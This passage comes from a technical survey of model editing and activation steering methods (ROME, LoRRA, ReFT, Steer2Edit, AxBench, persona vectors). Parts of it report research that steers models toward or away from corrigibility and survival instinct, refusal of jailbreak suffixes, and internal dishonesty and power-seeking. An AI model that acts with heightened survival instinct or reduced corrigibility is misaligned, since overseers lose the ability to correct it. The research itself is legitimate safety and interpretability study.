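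$$Wk - d\,(d^T W k) = (W - dd^T W)\,k$$

so one can store $W - dd^T W$ in place of $W$. Removing the direction from the whole residual stream takes the same change to every matrix that writes to it. Reversing the sign amplifies the direction instead, but amplification can't introduce a feature that is absent, because it only scales what is already there.

Other kinds of steering have no equivalent edit to $W$. SAKE's scope detector uses a separate model to make a yes-or-no decision, which no change to $W$ can reproduce. SAKE's map also multiplies the whole residual stream, which has no weights of its own, whereas $W$ receives only $k$.

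A constant steering vector can become a bias however researchers found it. Some use the gradient of a probe's score as the direction, where a probe is a classifier trained to detect a concept in the activations. As *WAQS* (2026) points out, a linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so this also gives a constant vector. The gradient of a nonlinear probe changes with the activation, so ordinary steering code has to recalculate it for every generated token.

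### ROME as steering with a gate

ROME moves the layer's output for any key by a multiple of the same correction. Call that multiple $g(k)$. The edited layer then computes

$$W'k = Wk + g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1}k}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}$$

This is steering with the vector $v_* - Wk_*$ at a strength of $g(k)$, which the layer sets afresh at every token. The function $g$ acts as a gate that opens in proportion to how closely the key matches the edited subject's key. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the correction was $(0, 2)$ and the gate is $g(k) = (0.25\,k_1 + k_2)/1.25$, which gives these values:

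| Key | $g(k)$ | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, the edited subject | 1 | $(0, 2)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.8 | $(0, 1.6)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.2 | $(0, 0.4)$ |
| $(4, -1)$ | 0 | $(0, 0)$ |

A constant steering vector fits the same formula with $g(k) = 1$ for every key.

ROME begins as activation steering, because Meng and colleagues search for $v_*$ by replacing an activation while the weights stay fixed. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes locate-and-edit methods in general as optimising such a vector and then integrating it into the weights. An engineer could stop after the search and write code that inserts the vector whenever a prompt names the Eiffel Tower. ROME's weight update makes that code unnecessary because the gate detects the name.

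The gate has no upper or lower limit. A key of $(2, 2)$ points in the same direction as the subject's key but is twice as long, so it gets twice the correction. For $(4, -2)$ the gate is −0.8, which pushes the output in the opposite direction. The gate also has no threshold, so even a weak match changes the output.

### How the gates go wrong

Constant steering has no gate, so only a large enough lead for "Paris" keeps the Louvre from moving with the Eiffel Tower.

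ROME's gate opens at the subject's name, so it stays nearly shut when a question leaves the name out, as in compositionality II. In a left-to-right model, the gate also can't depend on a relation that comes after the name. The key at "Tower" is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of", so both prompts get the full correction. The edit therefore needs a $v_*$ that changes the location but not the height. Essence drift occurs when $v_*$ changes too much else about the subject.

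SAKE replaces the gradual gate with a threshold on the meaning of the whole prompt. This can in principle take the relation into account, but if a prompt about the Louvre wrongly passes the threshold, SAKE applies the full map towards Rome. ROME would more often apply a small part of the correction to the Louvre, which may change the probabilities without changing the answer. The choice of specificity score could therefore affect which method looks better.

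Fine-tuning learns its gates from the training texts. One step of gradient descent on the edit prompt adds a separate correction for each token, with a gate of $k_i^T k$. Prompts about the Louvre share some words with the edit prompt, so they open some of these gates too. Training on further examples can keep the gates closed for such prompts, which is probably how the unedited facts in Gangadhar and Stratos's training data improved specificity.

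A model could also be designed with a sharper gate. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer whose MLP units tend to be almost fully on or almost fully off. In its deep layers, edits to these units were 50 to 184 times more local than edits in an ordinary transformer. Some units respond only when two features are both present, so they might let an edit depend on both the subject and the relation, which ROME's gate can't do.

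### LoRRA: training weights to reproduce steering

Contrast vectors steer strongly but need extra runs of the model for every input. Zou and colleagues therefore developed low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which does the extra runs during training instead.

To make a model more truthful, Zou and colleagues took questions and answers from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They ran the frozen model on each pair three times: as it was ($x$), with a request for a truthful answer ($x^+$), and with a request for an untruthful one ($x^-$). They then trained LoRA matrices on the attention weights to minimise

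$$\big\lVert h_{LoRA}(x) - \big[h(x) + \alpha\,(h(x^+) - h(x^-))\big]\big\rVert$$

Here $h$ is the frozen model's activation at a chosen layer and $h_{LoRA}$ is the trained model's activation at the same place. The expression in square brackets is the activation that steering would produce. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict certain words, LoRRA trains it to reproduce certain activations, so the training answers don't have to be unusually truthful. After training, the matrices can be merged into the weights.

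The next table shows the percentage accuracy of the Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the true option the highest probability.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation Addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
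| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

LoRRA kept about two thirds of the contrast vector's improvement with almost no extra computation, whereas contrast vectors more than tripled the computation needed to run the model. LoRRA also beat the fixed reading vector by 8 points on the smaller model and 5 on the larger. Part of that lead is probably because the trained weights can respond differently to different inputs, though the two methods also obtain their directions differently.

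### ReFT: training a change to the activations

Representation fine-tuning, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), uses gradient descent as fine-tuning does, but it trains a function that changes activations and leaves the model's weights frozen. The user chooses a layer and some token positions, usually the first few and last few of the prompt. The main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation $h$ at those positions with

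$$\Phi(h) = h + R^T(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $Rh$ measures $h$ along them. LoReFT replaces these $r$ measurements with new ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. ($W$ and $b$ are new parameters here, not parts of an MLP layer.)

In the earlier steering example, an activation consists of the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". If $R = (0, 1)$, $W = (1, 0)$ and $b = 1$, LoReFT sets the score for "Rome" to one more than the score for "Paris". The Eiffel Tower's activation goes from $(4, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$, and the Louvre's from $(5, 1)$ to $(5, 6)$.

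"Rome" now leads by exactly one point however far behind it was, so the push is strong enough on every prompt. But the model now places the Louvre in Rome too. The trained function can prevent this only if the activations distinguish the two subjects and the function learns from the training examples to use that difference.

A simpler version, DiReFT, uses $\Phi(h) = h + W_2^T(W_1h + b)$. If $W_1$ is zero, this adds only the constant vector $W_2^Tb$ to $h$, which is ordinary steering. Otherwise, the formula resembles LoRA applied to the residual stream.

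LoReFT uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. At rank 4, it uses about eight times as many as a steering vector. In the original tests, it beat LoRA on commonsense reasoning with several Llama models. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls rank-4 LoReFT a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering concepts. These tests cover tasks and concepts, so they don't show how well ReFT edits single facts.

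### Steer2Edit: turning steering vectors into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to edit. They compute a difference of means $v$ for the output of every attention and MLP layer. Each attention head and each MLP neuron then gets its own rank-one edit. If $W$ is the part of the weights through which it writes to the residual stream, the edit is

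$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\,\frac{(W^Tv)^T}{\lVert W^Tv\rVert}$$

For an input $x$, this edit moves the output along $v$ by an amount proportional to $v^TWx$, which measures how much the head or neuron was already writing in that direction. The edit therefore amplifies the component's existing contribution to the behaviour and has no effect when that contribution is zero.

The strength $\lambda$ depends on the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's output for an average input. It is positive for components that usually support the behaviour, negative for those that usually oppose it, and zero where the similarity is too weak, which leaves the component unchanged. The formulas need no gradient descent, but three settings that control the size and number of edits have to be tuned.

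Sun and colleagues tested whether the method makes chat models refuse harmful requests with suffixes designed to defeat safety training. They measured utility as average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. Figures are percentages, and the number after "Steering" is the steering strength.

| Model | Method | Attacks refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Unedited | 66.6 | 51.8 |
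| | Steering, 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| | Steering, 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Unedited | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| | Steering, 0.5 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| | Steering, 1.0 | 80.3 | 62.8 |
| | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

On Qwen, Steer2Edit refused 13 points more attacks than the best steering setting with the same utility. On Llama 2 70B, it refused far more attacks than steering did at any setting, but it lowered utility by 16 points, so a developer who needs that utility might prefer steering at 1.0. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Steer2Edit refused 88.1% of attacks and steering at 0.5 refused 60.5%, although both refused about the same share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests (66.4% and 65.8%). Sun and colleagues report that, across the main experiments, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline at matched utility by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness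 and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning.

Code that added $\Delta W x$ to each component's output while the model ran would give the same answers, so this advantage can't come from storing the change in the weights. The weight edit differs from ordinary steering in which components it changes and on which inputs. Storing the edit in the weights is useful in practice because the model then runs on standard software without extra code.

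Sun and colleagues tested the gate more directly in a control experiment, where they replaced $W^Tv$ with the component's average input, which makes the gate respond to nearly everything. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal rate barely changed (from 88.2% to 87.9%), but utility fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. In the truthfulness test on Llama 3 8B, utility fell from 62.7% to 25.3%. Utility was lower on five of the six models they tried, all except Gemma 2 2B.

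The choice of components also matters. With AUSteer, a steering method that amplifies selected units while the model runs, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 77.2% of attacks and had a utility of 30.2%. These results are much closer to Steer2Edit's 88.2% and 28.0% than those of ordinary steering. AUSteer and Steer2Edit select different components, so we can't use this comparison to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the gate.

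All of these tests concern behaviours rather than facts. Steer2Edit would probably be a poor way to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because few components write "Rome" in response to the tower's name before the edit, which leaves little to amplify.

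## Changing a behaviour instead of a fact

Editing a behaviour such as sycophancy doesn't replace an old object with a new one, so researchers can't score the edit by comparing two probabilities. They can still test it for efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and specificity. For efficacy, they check whether the trait changes, usually by having another language model rate it. For paraphrase generalisation, they check whether the change holds on new topics and in new formats, because a model may stop agreeing with users in multiple-choice tests but still do so in conversation. For specificity, they check whether the model keeps its other abilities.

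Specificity is the hardest of the three to define, because an edit against sycophancy should affect almost any conversation in which a user is wrong. Researchers therefore mostly check whether the model keeps its general knowledge, fluency and ability to follow instructions.

### Honesty as the first test case

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model asserts what it represents internally as true, even if that is wrong. They used TruthfulQA to look for a gap between the two. Under the standard method, which takes the most probable option as the model's answer, Llama 2 70B Chat got 29.9% right. When they instead took the option whose activations scored highest on a reading vector for truthfulness, accuracy was 66% to 70%, depending on the examples used to find the vector. They conclude that the model often gives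 answers that conflict with its internal representation of the truth, which they call dishonesty.

This conclusion is less secure because the same model reached 59.2% accuracy when they asked it to describe how truthful each option was. The standard test measures which text is probable, and common misconceptions are probable because people write them often. At least some of the gap may therefore come from the test.

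Steering narrowed the gap. Contrast vectors raised the 13B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%. Zou and colleagues report that asking for truthful answers in the prompt did not help, but *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that it helped a little. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions that two other models answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
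|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.4 | 40.5 |
| Request for a truthful answer | 34.3 | 46.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 36.8 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial representation engineering (ARE) | 52.1 | 60.1 |

Inference-time intervention steers a model by shifting the output of selected attention heads. ARE trains LoRA weights against a small classifier that learns to distinguish the model's ordinary activations from those it has when asked to be truthful. The model learns to produce ordinary activations that the classifier labels as truthful. Like LoRRA, ARE uses activations as the training target but stores the resulting change in the weights.

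Zhang and colleagues also trained both models in the opposite direction. Llama's accuracy fell to 11.8%, about half of the 22.6% expected from guessing. A model can score that far below chance only if it can still tell right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's accuracy fell to 22.0%, close to chance, so it may have lost some of that ability.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA measures only whether the trait changed. For immorality and power-seeking, Zou and colleagues also measured the effect on another ability, playing text-based games. They applied LoRRA to Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 30 games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scores both the points an agent earns and the harm it does. Training against the two traits slightly lowered the immorality score (from 100.2 to 93.5) and the power score (from 106.2 to 100.0), while the average reward barely changed (from 19.5 to 19.4).

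### Steering compared and combined with fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues compared contrastive activation addition with fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to choose either the answers that showed a behaviour or the opposite answers, and got above 90% accuracy on most of the held-out questions. They then gave the models open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate out of 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. In the table, "down" and "up" are the intended directions of change, with steering strengths of −1 and 1 respectively.

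| Behaviour | No change | Steering down | Fine-tuning down | Both down | Steering up | Fine-tuning up | Both up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 2.60 | 3.96 | 3.02 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 4.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |

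Fine-tuning changed corrigibility and survival instinct much more than steering did. But a model fine-tuned to choose sycophantic answers showed no sycophancy in free text, and fine-tuning against hallucination slightly increased it. Steering moved all four behaviours in the intended direction, though often not by much. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering generalises better because it acts on a representation of the behaviour that the model already has.

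A simpler explanation for fine-tuning's failures is that the model was trained only to output the letter "A" or "B", which is poor training for writing an honest paragraph. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise the fine-tuning. The sycophancy result is also weak evidence about reducing the trait, because the unedited model scored only 0.58 and was barely sycophantic to begin with.

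Steering can also add to the effect of a prompt. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave corrigible answers an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised this to 0.79, steering raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. For hallucinated answers, the prompt lowered the average probability from 0.54 to 0.47, steering lowered it to 0.42, and the two together did no better than steering alone.

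Sycophancy was again an exception, because steering in either direction lowered it. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) aims to control sycophancy in both directions and still uses contrastive activation addition as a baseline.

Steering seems to reduce general knowledge only slightly on average, but the loss is larger for the edits a developer is most likely to want. Panickssery and colleagues turned 570 MMLU questions into choices between two answers and measured the average probability the model assigned to the right one. It was 0.63 without steering, 0.58 after subtracting the sycophancy vector and 0.57 after subtracting the hallucination vector. Random guessing would score 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of the model's margin above guessing. Adding either vector raised the score by 0.01.

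### AxBench

Most early steering papers tested only a few behaviours and methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A typical task is to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to ordinary requests.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The model to be steered wrote another 72 responses, which showed its normal behaviour. To test a method, the researchers gave the model ten instructions from a general instruction dataset and generated up to 128 tokens for each. They tried 14 strengths for every steering method, chose the strength that worked best on five of the instructions and reported results on the other five.

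Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, as when a response mentions the bridge fluently but ignores the user's question.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average of all settings |
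|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.637 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

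Prompting scored highest, and its lead was wider on the larger model, which is presumably better at following instructions. The three kinds of fine-tuning came next, counting LoReFT, which trains a change to the activations. The average for fine-tuning all weights covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts. The ordinary steering vector, a difference of means, scored about a quarter as high as prompting.

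A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept, so they can look up a steering vector instead of building one. On AxBench, steering with these directions did worse than steering with a vector built by subtracting two averages.

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, uses gradient descent to find one vector that both detects the concept and steers towards it. During the test it adds that vector at a chosen strength, as the difference-of-means method does, but its average score was more than twice as high, so the difference must come from the vector itself. Training a vector by gradient descent isn't enough on its own, because one trained without the detection part scored only 0.026.

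The results also show that a vector that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection, scoring 0.940 (guessing gives 0.5), but among the worst for steering. Zou and colleagues had earlier found the same with a classifier for utility (how desirable a situation is), which was the most accurate of their methods but barely changed what the model wrote.

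AxBench is a less direct test of traits such as honesty. Its concepts come from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder directions, and Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. It is also easy to prompt a model to add a topic to an answer. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits and far lower on imitations of public figures. AxBench's ranking may therefore hold for adding content but not for changing a model's manner or attitude.

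### Methods that narrowed the gap

*On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) reports that by July 2025 newer methods had come closer to prompting on AxBench but still did worse. Wu, who was also first author of AxBench, singles out suppression, where the aim is to keep a concept out of the answer. A user can write a prompt that overrides an instruction not to mention something, but a change to the activations is harder to override. Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) resisted such attacks when prompting failed. On Gemma 2, RePS suppressed concepts as well as a steering method trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss, and on the larger Gemma 3 models it did better.

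This case is more relevant to sycophancy and hallucination, which developers usually want to reduce. It suggests that AxBench's main ranking, which is based on adding concepts, may overrate prompting as a way to reduce these traits when users actively try to bring them back.

Sparse autoencoders have also improved on their original poor results. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that they come close to the LoRA baseline on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the directions. The original results were therefore partly due to choosing the wrong directions. Supervision makes the method less appealing, though, because it requires labelled examples of the concept, and a difference of means needs only those examples.

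### Persona vectors: steering during or after training

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply steering to character traits. A developer describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automatic procedure builds a difference-of-means vector from the description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using these vectors to monitor a model's character and to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced as a side effect. It also reports work that builds ten vectors from the Big Five personality model, one for each end of each dimension, and combines them to control several traits at once.

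To suppress a trait after training, the developer subtracts the trait's vector from the model's activations whenever the model runs. This can damage the model's other abilities, judging by its MMLU scores when the sycophancy vector is subtracted.

The alternative is to steer during the fine-tuning that would cause the trait, and the developer then has to add the vector instead of subtracting it. Suppose the training texts reward a shift of $t\,v$ in the activations, where $v$ is the vector for sycophancy. If the developer adds $a\,v$ throughout training, the weights need to supply only the rest:

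$$t\,v - a\,v = (t-a)\,v$$

When training ends, the developer removes the added vector and the model keeps a shift of $(t-a)\,v$, which is zero when $a = t$. The finished model runs without steering, which avoids the damage from subtracting a vector at every token.

This calculation simplifies real training. The texts may encourage sycophancy on only some topics, and a constant vector can't match a shift that varies with the input. Training could also produce the trait through directions other than $v$. And the weights adapt to activations that contain the added vector, so removing it might affect other abilities. A fair comparison of steering during and after training has to measure general ability at settings that reduce the trait equally.

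### Can ROME change a moral judgement?

ROME stores a new value under the key for a subject, so it is hard to apply to a behaviour like sycophancy, which has no subject. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) avoids this problem by using behaviours that can be written almost as facts. Each record consists of an action, a verb and a judgement, such as "cheating on an exam", "illustrates" and "dishonesty". The edit replaces the judgement, in this case with "creativity". GPT-4 generated about 1,200 records, 300 for each of four ethical theories.

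Ripa and Davies applied five methods to GPT-2 XL with EasyEdit's default settings. For ROME, they used the action in place of the subject. SERAC uses a classifier to send relevant prompts to a second model, and IKE puts worked examples in the prompt. Scores are proportions averaged over the four theories.

| Method | Edit prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
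| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME could overwrite the model's judgement of an action, but the edit seldom carried over to other descriptions of the same action. After an edit to "cheating on an exam", the model keeps its old judgement of "bending the rules during an exam", because the new words produce a different key. ROME succeeded in 79% of cases when the verb was changed, which leaves the key almost intact. This dependence on wording is a serious limitation for moral judgements, because actions have no fixed names. It matters less for facts about the Eiffel Tower, which most people call by the same name.

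Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is more distributed across the model than factual knowledge, but the results don't require that explanation. Most of ROME's failures come from its dependence on wording, which would cause the same failures for a fact whose subject had many descriptions. Ripa and Davies also describe LoRA as external steering that leaves the base model unchanged, but LoRA's matrices are a change to the weights that a developer can merge into the model.

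Every method appeared to leave judgements of other actions nearly unchanged, with average changes in probability below 0.003. Ripa and Davies call this test limited, and there is good reason to distrust it. IKE passed it easily, although in-context editing scored only 0.17 for specificity on GPT-2 XL in tests by Cao and colleagues. A single word such as "dishonesty" also probably has a low probability before editing, which leaves little room for the measured change.

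A bigger limitation is that all these scores measure only a one-word completion. A model that completes "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" might still refuse to help a student cheat. An edit changes behaviour only if it affects the advice the model gives and what it agrees to do, and CounterMoral doesn't test either of these.

Rank-one weight edits can change behaviour if something other than a subject's name triggers them, as Steer2Edit's effect on refusals shows.

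### Do facts and behaviours belong in different layers?

The choice of layers can also affect whether a model learns when to apply a behaviour. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) applied LoRA to all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or to a group of eight early, middle or late layers. They taught the model five kinds of material, including 25 new facts, with eight training examples each, and 25 rules of behaviour, with ten each. Each rule specified how the model should respond in one kind of situation.

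The three measures are close to the three editing scores. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and paraphrased questions, transfer is accuracy on less similar ones, and boundedness is how often the model correctly avoids applying what it learned to situations that only resemble the right one. These are the percentages for the rules of behaviour, some of them calculated from the reported differences.

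| Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.0 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle | 88.0 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Late | 93.1 | 87.5 | 64.2 |

Training the late layers was enough to teach the model the response, but the model then used it in the wrong situations about a third of the time. Training the middle layers made the model much better at avoiding the response in those situations. The researchers checked whether this model had just stopped applying any rule, and found that it applied none in only 6.1% of the cases where a rule did apply.

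For facts, late layers transferred best of the three groups, at 63.1% compared with 20.4% for early layers. Training all layers gave 82.0% transfer but was 24 points worse on boundedness. The poor result for early layers is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning early layers of Llama 3 8B gave the best results on paraphrases. The two studies differ in how many facts they taught, which weights they trained and what they counted as transfer, so the advice to put facts in late layers may not hold for other ways of fine-tuning.

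Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment on four other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Middle layers beat late ones on boundedness for behaviour in all five models, and late layers beat early ones on transfer for facts in all five. But the choice of model accounted for more of the variation in the overall results (34.2%) than the kind of material did (25.0%), so a developer would still need to test several groups of layers on the model they want to edit.

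These results don't show that behaviours are stored in the middle layers, and Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim this. As with ROME, successfully changing one part of the model is poor evidence of where existing information is stored. The study also tested only LoRA. Steering vectors for sycophancy and similar traits work best about 40% of the way through Llama 2 7B Chat, which fits the result for middle layers. But these are general traits, with no situation in which the model should withhold the behaviour.

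### Matching the method to the behaviour

If the model already shows a trait to some degree, such as honesty or corrigibility, steering is a reasonable method to try after prompting. It needs only contrasting examples, it can add to the prompt's effect, and the developer can adjust its strength. Fine-tuning can produce much larger changes, but its training examples should resemble real use. Training a model to be less sycophantic, for example, requires whole conversations, including some in which the user is right, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree with everyone.

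A rule that applies only in certain situations calls for fine-tuning on examples where it applies and examples where it doesn't, or for a steering method that detects those situations. A constant vector is added regardless of the situation. For adding particular content to every answer, AxBench favours prompting, then fine-tuning. ROME is suitable only when the behaviour amounts to one judgement about something with a fairly fixed name.

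No experiment described here compares ROME, well-designed fine-tuning and steering on the same trait with all three scores. AxBench leaves out ROME, CounterMoral leaves out steering, and Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned only on answer letters. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier. Synthetic documents would be especially useful to include in such a comparison, because they could describe a model's behaviour in thousands of situations, whereas the usual steering vector reduces all its examples to a single direction.

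## Whether the model reasons from the edited fact

After an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy and change its travel advice and list of nearby sights to match. Its answers about the tower's height and the Louvre's location should stay the same.

The edit "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" leaves some consequences open. The tower was built for the 1889 world's fair in Paris, so if it is now in Rome, either the fair took place there or somebody moved the tower later. The edit is consistent with both, so a question about where the fair took place has no single right answer.

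### Questions that need a second fact

Multi-hop questions, like those in RippleEdits' compositionality tests, require the model to combine the edited fact with other knowledge. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model needs both that fact and its knowledge that people in Rome speak Italian to answer "What language do people speak in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?"

Two benchmarks from 2023 made this weakness well known. Cohen and colleagues used RippleEdits and found that editing methods were generally poor at updating facts related to the edited one. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, and found that methods that did well on simple recall were unreliable on these questions. ROME's low compositionality scores in the comparisons with SAKE and MEGA are consistent with both findings.

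Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that part of the failure comes from how researchers ask the questions. Many tests give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and check the next few words. The model therefore has to identify the father and recall his position before it writes anything.

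Training a model to complete the edit prompt does little to determine whether it will reason from the new fact. Suppose two edited models complete the prompt with "Rome". One has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the other has learned to output "Rome" whenever a prompt mentions the tower. Both fit the edit perfectly, so the training objective can't favour the first. Which one an editing method produces depends on other things, such as the layer it changes and its optimiser settings.

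A chat model can get round this by writing out the steps. Let $\varphi_1$ be what the model knows about which city a landmark is in, and $\varphi_2$ what it knows about the language of each city. The answer is then

$$\varphi_2\big(\varphi_1(\text{Eiffel Tower})\big) = \varphi_2(\text{Rome}) = \text{Italian}$$

The edit only has to change $\varphi_1$ for one landmark. The model already has $\varphi_2$, and its training as a chat assistant has taught it to combine facts.

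Ye and colleagues tested this on EVOKE, a benchmark of false edits that Mengqi Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. They made one edit at a time and asked the multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat, with no instruction to reason step by step. Another language model scored from 0 to 5 how well each answer used the new fact, and they converted the average to a score out of 100.

The next table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B. The three middle columns come from the older kind of test and show how often the model gave the new object a higher probability than the right answer, so lower is better. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an error in the "same subject" column means that the model gave "Rome" a higher probability than the right answer to a question about, say, the tower's height.

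| Method | Edit prompt | Errors: same subject, other relation | Errors: other subject, same relation | Errors: multi-hop | Multi-hop score in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.3 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 66.9 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 98.9 | 51.3 | 84.4 | 57.5 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 67.3 | 18.4 | 30.2 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 75.3 | 18.6 | 28.6 | 60.8 |

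The ROME-edited model's chat score is about ten times the unedited model's, so the edited model often reasons from the edited fact. Most of its answers got either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). When their answers were right, the edited model worked through the steps in order 81.3% of the time, compared with 75% for the unedited model.

One edit moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. Asked for the official languages of the station's country, the model placed the station in the Swiss canton of Aargau and correctly listed German, French, Italian and Romansh. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. The model correctly said where Tamil is an official language, but called the work a Tamil epic poem. This is the essence drift that Meng and colleagues saw with ROME, and it doesn't lower a score for using the new fact.

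These results weaken the claim that locate-and-edit methods can't support reasoning, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the chat format, because Ye and colleagues changed the scoring rule as well. The older test counts only how often the new object ranks above the right answer, whereas the chat score measures how well the whole answer uses the edit. They also used the chat format only for multi-hop questions, so it is unclear whether an edited model would wrongly answer "Rome" if a user asked for the Eiffel Tower's height.

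They report that stronger models generalise better from the same edit. MEMIT's chat scores on their four models, from least to most capable, were 47.4, 52.0, 57.6 and 60.8. But four models is a small sample, and fine-tuning doesn't follow the trend. It scored 33.0 on Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and less than 18 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The tendency to say "Rome" at every mention of the tower may come partly from the default learning rate. Most locate-and-edit methods search for the new value with a learning rate of 0.5, then shrink the resulting vector if it is too long. On Llama 3.1 8B, Ye and colleagues found that this produced vectors with lengths far outside the model's normal range. With a learning rate of 0.01 and up to 100 steps instead of 25, the vectors looked normal. MEMIT with these settings also beat MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints designed to prevent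 the problem, on every measure they compared.

### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can also fail on the edit prompt itself if the old answer appears earlier in the text. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, a ROME edit changes Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it goes back to Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt.

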